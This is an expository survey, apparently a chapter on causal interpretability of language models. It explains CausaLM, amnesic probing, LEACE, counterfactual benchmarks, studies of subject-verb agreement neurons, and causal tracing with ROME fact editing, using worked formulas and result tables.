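Vig and colleagues changed their input by replacing "nurse" with "man", but many other concepts aren't expressed by a single word. To measure how much a review's topic or a doctor's writing style influences a classifier this way, researchers would need a second text that differs only in that respect. In 2020, two groups instead altered the model's internal representation of the text.

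They also differed from the GPT-2 study in measuring concept effects, meaning how much the output depends on a property of the text, such as gender or sentiment, regardless of which components carry it. The GPT-2 study measured component effects, meaning how much of a known change in the input passes through a particular head or neuron.

### Why a counterfactual text is hard to write

*CausaLM* (Feder, Oved and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a commentary on one of Donald Trump's State of the Union addresses that contains adjectives such as "petty" and "vindictive". A classifier might label the article as negative because of the adjectives, or because it has learned to treat any article about Trump as negative. Since the politician influences which adjectives a writer chooses, comparing the average prediction for articles with and without such adjectives would mix the effect of the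 adjectives with that of the politician.

A program can delete the adjectives from an article, but changing which politician the article is about is much harder, because the topics, the other people mentioned and the adjectives would have to change too. If only the name were deleted, a classifier could probably still identify the politician from the rest of the text. People can write such counterfactual texts by hand, but this is slow and expensive, and Feder and colleagues thought that the language models of the time could rarely do it well enough.

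### CausaLM

Their method, CausaLM, makes a copy of the language model BERT forget one concept:

1. The researchers draw a causal graph of how the texts came about. Concepts such as the politician and the adjectives cause the text, the text determines BERT's representation, and the representation determines the prediction. The researchers choose a treated concept, whose effect they want to know, and control concepts, which may be correlated with it and which the representation should keep.
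2. They continue training the copy on BERT's original tasks, with two small classifiers attached. One predicts the treated concept from the representation, and the other predicts the control concept.
3. Both classifiers learn to predict as well as they can. The copy of BERT learns to help the control classifier and to hinder the other one.
4. The researchers train one sentiment classifier on the original BERT and another on the copy, and compare their predictions for the same texts.

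The training of the copy minimises

L = L_original + L_control − λ · L_treated

where each L is the error on one kind of task and λ sets how strongly the copy should forget. Because of the minus sign, BERT's own parameters move in the direction that makes the treated concept harder to predict. In the adjective experiments, the treated classifier has to say whether a hidden word is an adjective, while the control classifier labels the part of speech of all the other words.

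If p_k(i) is the probability that the original classifier gives to class k for text i, and q_k(i) is the probability from the classifier that uses the copy, then

estimated effect = average over texts i of the sum over classes k of |p_k(i) − q_k(i)|

If the probabilities of three classes change from 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 to 0.5, 0.1 and 0.4, the effect is 0.2 + 0.1 + 0.3 = 0.6.

Feder and colleagues tested this on data for which they could produce the counterfactual texts. For adjectives, they deleted every one from a set of reviews, so that "It's a lovely table" became "It's a table". For gender and race, they generated 33,738 sentences from 42 templates, and a classifier predicted the mood of each. "Sara feels excited as she walks to the gym" has a counterpart with Dan and "he", and another with Nia, a name from the list of African-American names. The known effect is the difference between the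 original classifier's predictions for the two versions. They also removed reviews or chose names so that the concept correlated with certain labels, which encouraged the classifier to rely on it.

| Concept | Added association with the label | Known effect | CausaLM | Iterative projection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adjectives | None | 0.397 | 0.385 | Not tested |
| Adjectives | Strong | 0.634 | 0.603 | Not tested |
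| Gender | None | 0.086 | 0.125 | 0.313 |
| Gender | Strong | 0.210 | 0.241 | 0.437 |
| Race | None | 0.014 | 0.046 | 0.591 |
| Race | Strong | 0.345 | 0.332 | 0.650 |

CausaLM's estimates were never off by more than 0.04, including in three tests with a weak association. Simply comparing reviews with many adjectives to reviews with few gave an effect of only 0.01 in the first row. Iterative projection, the method behind amnesic probing, greatly overestimated the effects, possibly because it doesn't protect the control concepts.

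However, an error of 0.03 is large for small effects. The estimate for race without an added association is more than three times the known effect. The formula adds up absolute differences, so chance differences between two separately trained classifiers can't cancel out.

The two columns also measure different things. The known effect of gender compares predictions for a man and a woman, while CausaLM compares predictions from a representation that contains gender and one that doesn't. If removing gender moved every prediction to the midpoint between those for the man and the woman, CausaLM would report half the known effect. The close match in these datasets therefore may not hold in others. Feder and colleagues acknowledge that their method can remove a concept but can't change its value.

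Researchers who have no counterfactual texts can at least check what information the copy of BERT has lost. New classifiers predicted gender or adjectives from it only slightly better than chance, while their accuracy on the control concepts fell by just 2 to 10 percentage points. The copy also helped to reduce bias. After training on the data with a strong association between gender and mood, the ordinary classifier labeled 92.4% of balanced test sentences correctly, compared with 97.1% for the classifier that used the copy.

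### Amnesic probing

Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, wanted to know whether BERT uses the information that a probe finds, which the probe alone can't show. They left BERT as it was and edited its representations just before it predicted a word:

1. Train a linear classifier to predict a property, such as part of speech, from the representation h. Its weights W show in which directions the property is readable.
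2. Project every representation onto the space where Wh = 0, so that this classifier has nothing left to use. For a single direction w of length one, the new representation is h − (w · h)w.
3. Train another classifier on the projected representations and remove its directions too. Repeat until a classifier does at most one percentage point better than always guessing the most common label.
4. Pass the result to BERT's output layer and count how often the model still predicts the right word.

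Any damage to a representation might make the predictions worse, so Elazar and colleagues also removed an equal number of random directions as a control. In a second control, they gave the correct value of the property back to the model and retrained the output layer. If accuracy recovered, the loss of that property was enough to explain the drop in accuracy.

Before any removal, BERT predicted about 94% of words correctly, because in this experiment it could see the word it had to predict.

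| Property | Probe accuracy | Directions removed | Word accuracy after removal | After removing random directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation to another word | 76.0% | 738 | 7.1% | 12.3% |
| Detailed part of speech | 89.5% | 585 | 12.3% | 56.5% |
| Basic part of speech | 92.3% | 264 | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Type of name (person, place etc.) | 93.5% | 133 | 83.1% | 92.6% |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1% | 36 | 94.2% | 93.8% |
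| End of a phrase | 83.1% | 22 | 94.3% | 93.9% |

Probes detected the start of a phrase with 85% accuracy, compared with 59% for always guessing the most common label, but removing this information did no harm. Elazar and colleagues found almost no rank correlation between probe accuracy and the effect of removal (magnitude about 0.09, p = 0.87). They tested only six properties, so this is weak evidence of a general rule. The phrase-boundary result is better evidence, because one clear case is enough to show that a property can be readable at some point in the network without being useful there.

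The result for grammatical relations is harder to interpret. The procedure removed 738 of the 768 dimensions in BERT's representations, and removing random directions was almost as harmful. Giving the relations back restored accuracy to only 74%. When Elazar and colleagues hid the word from BERT, the procedure removed all 768 dimensions, and word accuracy fell to 4.7%, the same as with random directions.

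Removing basic part-of-speech information gave a clearer result. With the word hidden, accuracy fell from 78% to 4% on conjunctions and from 82% to 17% on determiners, such as "the", but only from 43% to 34% on nouns. Knowing a word's part of speech narrows the choice much more for conjunctions, of which there are few, than for nouns, of which there are thousands.

The projection removes only the information that a linear classifier can read. When Elazar and colleagues removed basic parts of speech from one of the first seven layers, with the word visible, probes on later layers lost only 6 to 13 percentage points of accuracy. Later layers must have reconstructed the property from information the projection had left in place. The model may therefore still use a property even if removing it from an early layer has little effect.

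### Moving a representation to the other value

*Counterfactual Interventions Reveal the Causal Effect of Relative Clause Representations on Agreement Prediction* (2021) introduced AlterRep, which changes a property's value in a representation h instead of erasing the property. With a single direction w, erasing the property sets w · h to zero. Changing it to the other value gives w · h the opposite sign and a magnitude the researcher chooses, so 3 might become −4.

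The study used this to examine sentences that begin "The skater the officers love". The next verb belongs to the main clause, so it must be singular to agree with "skater". A model that doesn't track where the relative clause ends might make it agree with "officers". If BERT uses clause boundaries as English grammar requires, altering its representation of the hidden verb to indicate that the verb is inside the relative clause should make a plural verb more likely.

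This is a more specific test than erasure. Almost any damage can lower a model's accuracy, but random damage would not be expected to favour plural verbs when the representation is altered to mark a word as inside a relative clause and singular verbs when it is altered to mark it as outside one. The study found that the representation of relative clauses affects agreement.

### Exact erasure and correlated concepts

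In 2023 Belrose and colleagues published LEACE, a formula that removes all linearly readable information about a concept in one step. It makes the average representation the same for every value of the concept while changing the representations as little as possible. *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (2025) compared LEACE with iterative projection and with mean projection, a simpler method that also works with group averages. In two of the three cases tested, removing random directions did more harm than iterative projection, which leaves no evidence that the model used the concept. With the two newer methods, this didn't happen, and models recovered better when the erased concept was restored. LEACE and mean projection gave very similar results, so the study recommends starting with mean projection, which takes less computation.

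Correlated concepts remain a problem even when the erasure is exact. Suppose a model represents each text by two numbers, g for gender and a for profession. Each number is 1 in half of the texts and −1 in the other half, and the two are equal in 80% of texts. The model outputs 2a, so gender has no effect on the output.

- **Iterative projection** first removes g. The next classifier can still guess gender from profession with 80% accuracy, so the procedure removes a as well. The output becomes zero, a change of 2 for every text.
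- **LEACE** removes g and replaces a with a − 0.6g, whose average is the same for both genders. The output changes by 1.2 for every text.

Both methods estimate a nonzero effect of gender when the true effect is zero. Removing g alone would leave the output unchanged, but a classifier could still predict gender from a. No method can remove every trace of gender from this representation and also keep everything about profession. The same conflict arises in CausaLM when the treated and control concepts are strongly correlated, because it trains BERT to remove information about the treated concept and keep information about the control concept.

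The second control in amnesic probing would not reveal this mistake. If a later layer gets g back after LEACE, it can add 0.6g to a − 0.6g and recover a exactly. Accuracy would then return to normal. This would seem to confirm that losing gender caused the damage, even though the model never used gender. Elazar and colleagues concede that their procedure may remove unrelated properties even when this control succeeds.

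### Natural, controlled or neither

Suppose erasure worked perfectly. Let M be the part of the representation that encodes the concept, and let m₀ be the value that erasure gives it in every text. The measured effect is then

Y(x) − Y(x, m₀)

This quantity equals the natural indirect effect (NIE) with the sign reversed only if m₀ is M(x'), the value that M takes on another text. It isn't a controlled direct effect (CDE), which compares two inputs.

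This can be roughly true for a symptom. A patient's description either mentions a headache or doesn't, so a representation without the headache may resemble that of a real text. But English sentences about a particular person usually reveal gender through words such as "he" and "her", so a representation with no gender may be one that no ordinary text produces. AlterRep comes closer to the NIE because it is designed to produce a value that real texts have, though the researcher chooses the exact position instead of copying it from a run on x'.

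If a researcher has both texts, erasing the concept in each gives a familiar quantity:

[Y(x') − Y(x', m₀)] − [Y(x) − Y(x, m₀)] = TE − CDE(m₀)

This is the preventable share of the total effect, as in the aspirin example.

CausaLM's estimate doesn't fit any of these definitions, because it compares two trained classifiers. A classifier trained on a representation without adjectives can learn to rely more on nouns and verbs. The estimated effect would then be smaller than the effect of removing adjectives while keeping the original classifier.

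Concepts can also mediate one another's effects. In one of Feder and colleagues' examples, a patient's depression influences the treatment a doctor recommends, and a classifier predicts from the doctor's note whether the patient should stay in hospital. The mediator is the recommendation, a concept in the text rather than a neuron or attention head. CausaLM would measure depression's direct effect together with its indirect effect through the recommendation, because it can't remove depression from the representation while keeping everything about the recommendation that depends on it. If depression alone determined the recommendation, Feder and colleagues think the method could not estimate the effect of either.

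### Benchmarks with edited and generated texts

To test such methods on more natural language, *CEBaB* (2022) provided restaurant reviews and versions in which people had changed one of four concepts, for example by turning praise of the food into criticism. The change in a model's prediction between the two versions serves as the reference effect. According to Toker, Calderon and colleagues (2026), in *LIBERTy*, many popular explanation methods estimated these effects poorly, often doing no better than finding another review with similar concepts and comparing the two predictions.

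*Causal Proxy Models for Concept-Based Model Explanations* (2022) trained a second model to imitate how the original model responds to both reviews and approximate counterfactuals. The second model can predict the effect of a concept, but it may compute its answers differently from the original, so good predictions don't show which of the original's components carry the concept.

By 2023, language models were good enough to write the counterfactual texts themselves. Gat and colleagues asked a model to change one concept in a review while keeping possible confounders fixed, and this method gave the best explanations on *CEBaB*.

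Toker and colleagues then built a benchmark, LIBERTy, in which equations determine how the concepts influence one another. Its three datasets contain interviews with nurses, descriptions of symptoms, and personal statements by job applicants. In the interviews, a nurse's department depends on gender g (1 for male), a code r for race, and a random number e:

department = 0.5g + 0.4r + 0.4 + e, rounded to the nearest whole number from 0 to 3

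In one example, a male nurse has r = 0. If e is 0.8, the formula gives 1.7, which rounds to 2, the code for psychiatry, so he works in that department. Changing only the gender gives 1.2, which rounds to 1, so the female version works in intensive care. GPT-4o writes both interviews from the resulting values, using the same template and personal details. The comparison therefore measures the total effect of gender, including its effect through the department.

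Model-written counterfactual texts performed best on *CEBaB* but not on this benchmark, where Gemini 1.5 Pro wrote them. Toker and colleagues measured how often each method correctly identified which of two changes has the larger effect on a prediction. The method using Gemini's texts was right 49% of the time, about the rate expected by chance. The best method was right 74% of the time. It finds existing texts that have the desired value of the concept and are otherwise similar, and compares the model's predictions for them. To judge similarity, it uses a DeBERTa model trained to predict the same label as the classifier under study. This may give the method an advantage when that classifier is also a DeBERTa model. Its score was 88% for DeBERTa and 70% for GPT-4o.

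Toker and colleagues suggest that model-written texts did well on *CEBaB* because language models edit short reviews much as people do. The two benchmarks also measure different effects. In CEBaB, a person who changes only what a review says about the food keeps the other concepts fixed, which gives something closer to a direct effect, while in LIBERTy the other concepts can change as a result of the edit.

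The instructions to Gemini partly test this explanation. One prompt told it to keep every other concept fixed, and another told it to fix only the confounders and let the mediators vary. *LIBERTy* describes the second prompt as the best, but its table shows a slightly better score for the first, 58% compared with 54%. Letting the mediators vary may not help much if Gemini has to guess how they would change. The interview with the male nurse doesn't reveal that e is 0.8, so Gemini can't work out that his female counterpart would be in intensive care.

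LEACE scored 46%, again no better than chance. Toker and colleagues tested it only on the symptom descriptions and with three of the five models, so its average isn't directly comparable with the others. They left out the other two datasets because erasure is poorly defined for gender and occupation, where changing the concept replaces one value with another and no value means "absent".

Random sampling creates a further problem for counterfactual texts, because two runs of a model can differ even if nobody changes anything. Toker and colleagues avoid this by always taking the most probable next word. *Gumbel Counterfactual Generation From Language Models* (2024) treats the language model as a set of structural equations and the random choices as their noise terms. Researchers can then alter the model's representations and ask how a particular text would have read with the same random choices.

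Researchers can also use the LIBERTy texts to measure a model's sensitivity to a concept without an explanation method. Changing an applicant's gender changed GPT-4o's predictions by 0.208 on average, compared with 0.369 for the label in the underlying equations. Toker and colleagues think that training after the initial language modelling has made such models less sensitive to demographic information. But in the nurse interviews, GPT-4o responded more strongly to race than the other four models did, with an average change of 0.724 compared with 0.484 in the equations.

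## Subject-verb agreement, from 2021

In English, a present-tense verb agrees with its subject, as in "the key is" and "the keys are". The prompt "The key to the cabinets" makes the choice harder because the noun closest to the verb is plural. Linguists call such a noun an agreement attractor. A model that matched the verb to the most recent noun would continue with "are", while one that tracked the sentence's structure would continue with "is".

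Language models usually produce verbs that agree with their subjects. Finlayson, Shieber and colleagues (2021), in *Causal Analysis of Syntactic Agreement Mechanisms in Neural Language Models*, borrowed the design of the GPT-2 gender study to find the neurons responsible. Agreement suits this design because nobody disputes which verb form is correct.

### Six sentence structures

The study used templates to generate 300 prompts for each of six structures. The templates made it less likely that the models had seen the same word combinations in training.

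| Structure | Example | Between subject and verb |
|---|---|---|
| Simple agreement | The athlete confuses | Nothing |
| Within a relative clause | The friend that the lawyers like | Nothing |
| Across one adverb | The kids gently admire | An adverb |
| Across two adverbs | The father openly and deliberately avoids | Two adverbs |
| Across a prepositional phrase | The mother behind the cars approves | An attractor, "cars" |
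| Across a relative clause | The farmer that the parents love confuses | An attractor, "parents", and its verb |

In the second structure, the attractor "friend" comes before the subject "lawyers".

The change of input, "swap-number", replaces a singular subject with its plural or the reverse. The outcome is again a ratio:

Y = P(verb form that is wrong after x) / P(verb form that is right after x)

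If x is "The athlete", Y is the probability of "confuse" divided by the probability of "confuses". Y should be far below 1 after x and far above 1 after x', "The athletes". As in the gender study, the total effect is Y(x') / Y(x) − 1.

This total effect is the product of the model's preferences for the right verb form after each subject, minus 1. Suppose the right form is 50 times as probable as the wrong one after the singular subject, and 80 times as probable after the plural. Then Y(x) is 1/50, Y(x') is 80, and the total effect is 50 · 80 − 1 = 3,999. It is the same whichever prompt is the reference. If the two preferences are equal, a total effect of 1,000 requires the right form to be only about 32 times as probable as the wrong one after each subject.

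### Adverbs, attractors and plural subjects

When the verb directly followed the subject, total effects in GPT-2 ranged from about 1,000 to 5,000, depending on model size. In the gender study, none exceeded 250. Larger models did not consistently have larger effects, although earlier work had found that they choose the right verb more often. In models with random weights, the effects were close to zero.

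Adverbs raised the total effect, which is surprising because they move the verb further from its subject. Finlayson and colleagues suspect that an adverb signals that a verb is coming. Both verb forms became more probable after an adverb, and the correct one gained more. Attractors between subject and verb lowered the total effect. The kind of material matters more than its length, since adverbs such as "openly and deliberately" are as long as attractor phrases such as "behind the cars" but have the opposite effect.

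Finlayson and colleagues also measured each preference separately, because the total effect can't show whether singular or plural subjects are easier. In GPT-2 Medium, the preference for the right verb was stronger after plural subjects in every structure, regardless of the attractor's number. They suggest that the model treats the plural form as a default, because English verbs add an ending only in the third person singular. For a given subject, the preference was still stronger with an attractor of the same number than with one of the opposite number.

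### Two patterns across the layers

To locate the effect, Finlayson and colleagues measured the natural indirect effect (NIE) of each neuron separately, as the gender study did. For each layer, they then averaged the 5% of neurons with the largest effects. GPT-2 showed two patterns:

- If the verb directly follows the subject, the effect keeps growing towards the top layers.
- If anything comes between them, the effect is high at layer 0, peaks again in the upper-middle layers, and falls to zero at the top.

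A single adverb between subject and verb was enough to produce the second pattern. Finlayson and colleagues concluded that GPT-2 has two distinct mechanisms for agreement, one of which is active only when subject and verb are adjacent. Larger versions showed the same patterns, but the effects had lower peaks and were spread over more layers.

Transformer-XL also showed both patterns. XLNet showed only one, which resembled GPT-2's pattern for separated words and approached zero in the last layer for every structure. XLNet is trained on words in many different orders, and Finlayson and colleagues conjecture that this kept it from developing a separate mechanism for adjacent words.

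In GPT-2 with random weights, the indirect effects were tiny, peaking at layer 0 and staying near zero in the layers above. Training must therefore have produced nearly all of the measured effect, but this control can't show whether training produced one mechanism or two.

### How one mechanism could produce both patterns

The gender study examined the neurons at the position of the changed word. The fall to zero suggests that this study did too, with the subject as the changed word.

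Suppose GPT-2 has a single mechanism. Its early layers mark the subject's number, a head in layer 15 copies the mark to the position that predicts the verb, and later layers turn it into a preference for one verb form. After "The athlete", the model predicts the verb from the subject's own position, so changing a neuron there can affect the output even in the last layer. After "The athlete gently", it predicts the verb from "gently", so changing neurons at "athlete" has no effect once the head has copied the number. The pattern of effects across layers therefore differs between the two cases even though the mechanism is the same, and a single adverb changes the pattern as much as a whole clause does.

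The architecture requires the effect to be zero at the top layer, but it doesn't require the peak in the upper-middle layers. That peak is an empirical finding, and may show where attention heads pick up the subject's number. XLNet's single pattern has a similar explanation, since XLNet predicts a word from a placeholder at that word's own position. The subject's position therefore never produces the prediction directly, even if the verb comes next.

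Results from masked models are harder to explain this way. Mueller, Xia and Linzen (2022), in *Causal Analysis of Syntactic Agreement Neurons in Multilingual Language Models*, repeated the analysis in English, French, German, Dutch and Finnish. They studied XGLM, which predicts the next word in many languages, along with multilingual BERT and a separate BERT-style model for each language. Each language again showed two patterns, one when the subject and verb were adjacent and another when they were separated. In BERT, the masked verb has its own position whether or not it is next to the subject, so something else must differ between the structures. Even so, Mueller and colleagues write that their findings can't distinguish between two mechanisms and a single one whose information the model uses differently depending on the sentence.

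A better test is to find components using one sentence structure and try them on another. *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit* (Yao, Boguraev and colleagues, 2026) does this in Pythia-1B, an open model with 16 layers. Using only sentences like "The key to the cabinet", they found 18 feed-forward neurons and one attention head that carry most of the effect. Ten of the neurons process grammatical number at the subject, the head moves this information to the position that predicts the verb, and the other eight neurons influence the choice of verb form.

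The outcome was the log ratio of the two verb probabilities. "Sufficiency" in the table is the NIE of all these components together as a share of the total effect. "Necessity" is the share of the model's preference for the right verb that disappears when the components are set to their average values.

| Test sentences | Necessity | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|
| Across a prepositional phrase | 78% | 83% |
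| Across a subject relative clause | 86% | 89% |
| Across an object relative clause | 76% | 80% |
| Nothing in between | 67% | 78% |
| Sentences from Wikipedia | 73% | 82% |

The components found using sentences that separate the subject and verb thus account for most of the effect in sentences where the two are adjacent. This is evidence against two entirely distinct mechanisms, at least in this model. But when the subject and verb are adjacent, the ten subject neurons can affect the output without the head, so the result is better evidence for a shared way of detecting the subject's number than for a shared way of moving that information. The set of components also failed on some sentences with an added adverb, and Yao and colleagues chose the components partly by hand.

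### The missing attention heads

Finlayson and colleagues also measured the NIE of each attention head in GPT-2 small, but found no consistent pattern. Positive and negative effects were about equally common, and for most structures they added up to nearly zero. The researchers suggest that these effects may be noise.

Attention heads must still matter when words separate the subject from the verb, because no other component can move the subject's number to a later position. The null result makes sense if the study replaced only the attention weights, as the gender study did. A head that attends to the subject whether it is singular or plural would have almost the same weights in both runs, even though the content it copies would change.

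Replacing a head's whole output gives clearer results. In Pythia-1B, head 13-7 alone has an NIE equal to 68% of the total effect on sentences with a prepositional phrase. Yao and colleagues also followed the model through training. After 2,000 of 143,000 steps, it already chose the right verbs for 99% of sentence pairs, but two heads in layer 15 then carried the grammatical number. Head 13-7 took over later while accuracy stayed high, so the effect can move to a different head with little change in behaviour.

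### Shared neurons as evidence of a shared mechanism

If two structures depend on the same neurons, they may share a mechanism even when their layer patterns differ. Finlayson and colleagues took the 5% of neurons with the largest NIEs in each layer and counted how many each pair of structures shared. They compared these counts with a similarity score based on features such as the distance between subject and verb and the presence of a relative clause. In layer 21 of GPT-2 Medium, grammatically similar structures shared more neurons. But the layer shown is the one that best matches the score, so the match is probably weaker in other layers.

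The results for XLNet show how unreliable these inferences can be. XLNet had a single pattern across its layers for all syntactic structures, which suggests that one mechanism handles them all. But the structures had fewer neurons in common than in the other models, which suggests specialised mechanisms. Finlayson and colleagues acknowledge that these findings conflict.

Mueller and colleagues took the 30 neurons with the largest NIEs in the whole model for each structure. Within a language, different structures shared many of these neurons. Two random sets of 30 from BERT's 9,984 neurons would have only an 8.6% chance of sharing at least one. To check whether the neurons just track common word pairs, they swapped words in pairs such as "coaxial cable" and "police officer". The neurons that mattered for these pairs barely overlapped with the agreement neurons. But the overlap between sets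 of agreement neurons dropped somewhat when they tested the same structure with shorter, more common words, so some of the neurons may respond to particular words.

The overlap was much lower across languages. It was still greater than chance in XGLM, but mostly not in multilingual BERT. In both models, the layer patterns looked similar across languages, so similar patterns don't require the same neurons either.

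Multilingual BERT also had total effects close to zero in many cases, yet changing only its most influential neurons gave an NIE of about 340 for simple agreement. Many other neurons weakly favour the wrong verb and cancel out this effect. Mueller and colleagues infer that behavioural tests underestimate how sensitive such models are to grammar. Parts of the model have that sensitivity, but any ordinary sentence that changes the helpful neurons also changes the others.

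### Units selected without mediation analysis

In *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units within large language models*, Kryvosheieva, de Varda and colleagues (2025) looked for units shared across 67 grammatical phenomena in seven models. For each phenomenon, they compared activations at the end of grammatical and ungrammatical sentences and selected the 1% of units whose activations differed most clearly in magnitude. Subject-verb agreement, agreement between determiners and nouns ("these books"), and agreement between pronouns such as "herself" and the words they refer to shared 15 to 23% of their selected units on average. Each shared only 6 to 8% with phenomena that don't involve agreement.

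Unlike mediation analysis, which selects units by their effect on the output, this method selects them by how their activations differ. A selected unit may therefore respond to a wrong verb after it appears without helping to choose the right one. As a control, the researchers replaced nouns or verbs but kept the sentences grammatical, and the units selected this way had a 13% overlap with the agreement units. Some of the sharing may therefore reflect a general response to unexpected words.

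The study tested the units' influence by setting them to zero. Accuracy fell by 7.6 percentage points on average, compared with 1.7 for random units, but the drop ranged from 0.8 points in DeepSeek's model to 20.9 in Gemma. Setting units to zero, like erasing a concept, generally doesn't measure an NIE. The test also covered each phenomenon's full set of units, so it can't show that the shared ones matter for several kinds of agreement. Kryvosheieva and colleagues describe their analyses as primarily correlational.

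### Patching heads across constructions and languages

In *Fine-Grained Analysis of Shared Syntactic Mechanisms in Language Models*, Kumon and Yanaka (2026) returned to activation patching to study sentences such as "The man knows who the teacher liked", where "who" is the object of the later verb "liked". Across seven constructions of this kind, the same few heads of Pythia-1B had large effects, especially 7-5, 7-6 and 9-2. Kumon and Yanaka found no such common mechanism for words like "any", which need a suitable context such as a negation.

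Kumon and Yanaka then multiplied the outputs of those three heads by up to 1.5, which is no longer mediation analysis because the new values don't come from another prompt. The model improved on the original constructions. It also improved on subject-verb agreement, but only when a prepositional phrase or relative clause came between the subject and verb. The three heads may therefore help with sentence structure more generally. None of them is head 13-7, which carries the subject's number in the same model, so just counting shared heads could miss this connection.

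Gidi, Almudévar and colleagues (2026), in *Shared Circuits for Shared Grammar*, patched the outputs of attention heads in models from five families, using text in 29 languages. Within each model, they compared each head's effect on the verb ending across languages. Languages whose verbs change with the subject had similar patterns of important heads, while languages without such endings were less similar to them. English became more like the first group in the third person singular, where its verbs take an ending.

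This suggests more sharing between languages than the neuron counts from 2022 did, but the 2022 study counted the top few neurons, while Gidi and colleagues correlated the effects of all heads. Their prompts also named the verb and asked for its conjugation, so the heads they found may not play the same role in ordinary sentences.

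## Tracing factual recall, from 2022

In studies of gender and agreement, researchers could swap one word and know how the output should change. Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, looked for where a model stores facts, such as the Space Needle's city. Their method, causal tracing, compares a prompt with a copy in which random noise hides the subject.

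### Three runs on one prompt

The prompt is "The Space Needle is in downtown", and the right continuation is "Seattle".

1. Run the model on the prompt and store every hidden state, meaning the residual stream at one position after one layer.
2. Run it again, but add random noise to the initial vectors of the subject's tokens. The noise has three times the standard deviation of ordinary token vectors, so the model loses much of the information about which building the prompt mentions.
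3. Repeat the noisy run, but put back one hidden state from the clean run and let the later layers work with it.

The outcome Y is the probability of "Seattle". The noisy prompt is the reference input x, the clean prompt is x', and the restored hidden state is the mediator M. The change in Y from the second run to the third is therefore the NIE, which Meng and colleagues call the indirect effect. They found direct effects too noisy to be informative.

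*Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) gives figures for the nearly identical prompt "The Space Needle is in the city of". The probability of "Seattle" is 0.923 in the clean run and 0.001 in the noisy run, so the total effect is 0.922. If restoring a hidden state raised the probability to 0.5, its indirect effect would be 0.499, or 54% of the total.

Part of the result follows from the architecture. The model splits the subject into "The", "Space", "Need" and "le". Before the first layer, restoring the vector at "le" repairs only one of the four noisy tokens. After a few layers, attention heads may have brought information from the other three to "le", so restoring the vector there can repair more. After the last layer it repairs nothing, as in the gender study. At the last word of the prompt, the effect of restoring the vector must grow from zero to the total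 effect. Only an experiment can show which subject token matters most, and in which layers.

### Average effects over 1,000 facts

Meng and colleagues traced 1,000 facts that GPT-2 XL, with 48 layers, completes correctly. On average, the noise reduced the probability of the right answer from 27.0% to 8.5%, and they report an average total effect of 18.6 percentage points. The largest average indirect effects were these:

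| Restored values | Position | Average indirect effect |
|---|---|---|
| One hidden state, layer 15 | Last subject token | 8.7 points |
| Feed-forward outputs of ten layers, around layer 17 | Last subject token | 6.6 points |
| Attention outputs of ten layers | Last subject token | 1.6 points |
| Attention outputs of ten layers, around layer 32 | Last word of the prompt | 8.0 points |

The effect at the end of the prompt was expected, but the effect at the last subject token was new. At that token, feed-forward blocks mattered about four times as much as attention. Restoring the output of a single block had almost no effect, so the study restored ten at a time. The result can therefore only identify a range of layers. The 8.7-point figure is also slightly uncertain because, according to an appendix, restoring layer 15 raised the average probability to 15.0%, which would be an effect of only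 6.5 points.

Individual prompts varied around the averages. The decisive token was "Windows" for "Windows Media Player" and "Mitsubishi" for the headquarters of Mitsubishi Electric. The model's answer about where Madame de Montesson died depended mainly on "Madame", so it seems more likely to have guessed from the French title than recalled facts about her life. The overall pattern held in models of up to 20 billion parameters and with other kinds of noise, provided the noise was strong enough.

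Meng and colleagues suggest that the middle feed-forward blocks receive a description of the subject and add facts about it to the stream, and that attention later copies this information to the end of the prompt. But GPT-2 processes text from left to right, so the hidden state at "le" is the same whether the prompt continues with "is in downtown" or "was designed by". That state may contain many facts about the building, or only identify the building, with later components retrieving the city. Restoring it would make "Seattle" more likely either way.

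### Freezing the feed-forward blocks

To learn more about the feed-forward blocks, Meng and colleagues changed the third run. They again restored a hidden state at a subject token, but kept that token's outputs from later feed-forward blocks fixed at their values from the noisy run.

Suppose the restored state is at "le" after layer 5. Its influence can reach the output along two kinds of path. Some pass through a later feed-forward block at "le". Others avoid all of these blocks, for instance when an attention head copies part of the restored state directly to the end of the prompt. With the blocks frozen, the clean information can't pass through them. If F stands for their outputs, the remaining effect is

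Y(x, M(x'), F(x)) − Y(x)

This is a path-specific effect, carried only by the paths that avoid the frozen blocks. The difference between the ordinary indirect effect and this one shows how much of the effect is lost when the blocks are frozen. That difference includes any interaction between the blocks and the other paths, so it isn't simply the effect the blocks would have alone.

Freezing the feed-forward blocks removed the effect of restoring the lowest layers but made little difference to the effect of restoring higher ones. Freezing attention did not produce this pattern. The effect of restoring a low layer therefore depends on the feed-forward blocks above it, while a state from a higher layer already includes their contribution. This is good evidence that the blocks do something essential at the subject. They might look up facts, or they might combine "Space", "Need" and "le" into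 a representation of one building. Freezing them would interrupt either process.

### Editing the facts

Meng and colleagues tested their hypothesis by changing the model's weights. Their editing method, ROME, treats the second matrix W of a feed-forward block as a memory that turns a key k, the block's neuron values, into a value v = Wk, its output. To move the Space Needle to Paris, ROME takes the key k* at the subject's last token and searches for a value v* that makes the model answer "Paris". It then replaces W with

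Ŵ = W + (v* − Wk*)(C⁻¹k*)ᵀ / ((C⁻¹k*)ᵀk*)

Multiplying Ŵ by k* gives exactly v*. The matrix C, estimated from Wikipedia text, records which neuron values tend to occur together and helps keep the change from disturbing other memories.

In a test on 7,500 false facts, the edited GPT-2 XL gave the false answer a higher probability than the true one in 100% of cases, and in 96.4% when the prompt was reworded. For related subjects whose answers should not have changed, it gave the true answer the higher probability in 75.4% of cases, down from 78.1% before editing. On average, edits worked best at the last subject token and in the middle layers, and generalised best at layer 18. These locations matched the causal traces, which Meng and colleagues took as confirmation that these blocks store the facts.

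Hase and colleagues pointed out that two averages can agree even if the trace of a particular fact says nothing about where to edit that fact. They traced 652 facts in GPT-J, a model with 28 layers, and edited each of them at nine different layers. They measured the success of an edit as

rewrite score = (p_after − p_before) / (1 − p_before)

where p is the probability of the new, false answer. Raising "Paris" from 0.02 to 0.99 would give a score of 0.97 / 0.98, or about 0.99. For each layer, they also measured the share of the total effect that returned when they restored five neighbouring feed-forward outputs, using the token with the largest effect.

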